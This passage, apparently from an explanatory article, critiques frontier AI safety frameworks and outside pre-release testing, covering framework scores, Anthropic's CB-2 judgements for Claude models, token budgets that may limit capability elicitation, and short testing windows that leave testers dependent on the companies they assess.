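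The safety frameworks behind the reports are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The study measures only what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better than its score suggests, but vague commitments make that hard to check.

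Anthropic addresses some of this in its 2026 reports. It names the failures that keep a model below CB-2, so readers know more about the company's reasoning than they did with Sonnet 4. It also publishes regular risk reports on all its models, and in the August edition it lists changes to its rules on redaction and outside review.

The complaint about cut-offs still largely holds, since Anthropic hasn't said what test result would show that a model had crossed CB-2. It is also doubtful that every test drew out the model's full ability, and at least one may not have. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that human participants in an RNA sequence design task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model could use up to one million tokens, worth about $50, while the humans had two to three hours of paid expert time. AISI allows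 100 times as many tokens in its tests of long cyber attacks. A design task may need fewer, but a plot of scores against tokens would have shown whether the limit held the model back.

The reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. They are more worried that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had arranged one for other risks.

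The outside review of Opus 5.5 has a similar gap. METR (2026) tested whether the model would speed up AI research and did not cover biology or cyber. METR had access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Less time to test

Ten business days may be generous by current standards. Some outside testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks. Many also share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

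Such limits can matter as much as the deadline. If a tester may use one million tokens an hour, one attempt with AISI's budget of 100 million takes more than four days, so two weeks of continuous running allow three attempts. If all three fail, the usual 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is still about 63%. (The hourly limit is invented.)

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built from serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include governments.

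Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. Testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, which gives them a reason not to complain about a deadline or publish a harsh review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, because a model can already do harm inside the company. Earlier access would also give testers more time. They would still have to repeat at least some tests on the finished model, because it can be much stronger than the version they first tested, as happened with Mythos Preview.
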